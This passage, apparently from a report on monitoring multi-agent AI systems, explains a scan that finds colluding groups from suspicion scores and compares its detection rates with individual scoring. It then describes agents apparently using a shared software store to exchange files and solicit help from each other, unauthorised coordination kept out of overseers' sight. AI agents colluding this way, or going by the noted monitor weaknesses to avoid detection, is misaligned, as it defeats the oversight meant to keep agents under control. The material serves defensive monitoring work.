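and picks the set with the highest result. Suppose two agents out of eight have a suspicion score of 3 and the others have 0. The pair gets 3 ÷ √(1/2 + 1/6), or about 3.7. Either of the two alone gets 2.4, and the pair plus one innocent agent gets 2.7, so the method selects exactly the right two. It doesn't need to know in advance how many agents are involved. It also needn't try all 254 possible sets, because the best set of any size always consists of the highest-scoring agents, which leaves seven to check.

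In the committees tested, this scan caught 76% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while using the highest individual score caught 86%. The scan was better at identifying who was involved. Both figures depend on the improved probe, which mostly detected the instruction to collude, so they are weak evidence of how well either method would detect groups that form without one.

Monitoring shared resources has an advantage over all the agent-by-agent methods because agents need some common place to exchange information. Watching that place doesn't require a theory of what the agents are planning or access to their internal activity. OpenAI's store was meant to supply agents with software, so any file an agent wrote there was unusual, whatever its content. OpenAI traces the first such file to 20 April 2026, 22 days before the first message asking other agents for help.

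That one file would probably not have justified stopping anything. But simply counting the files agents wrote and the agents that later opened them would have shown use of the store growing before anyone knew what the messages were for. OpenAI is now adding this kind of monitoring across its research systems, and it plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs as one reason to escalate.
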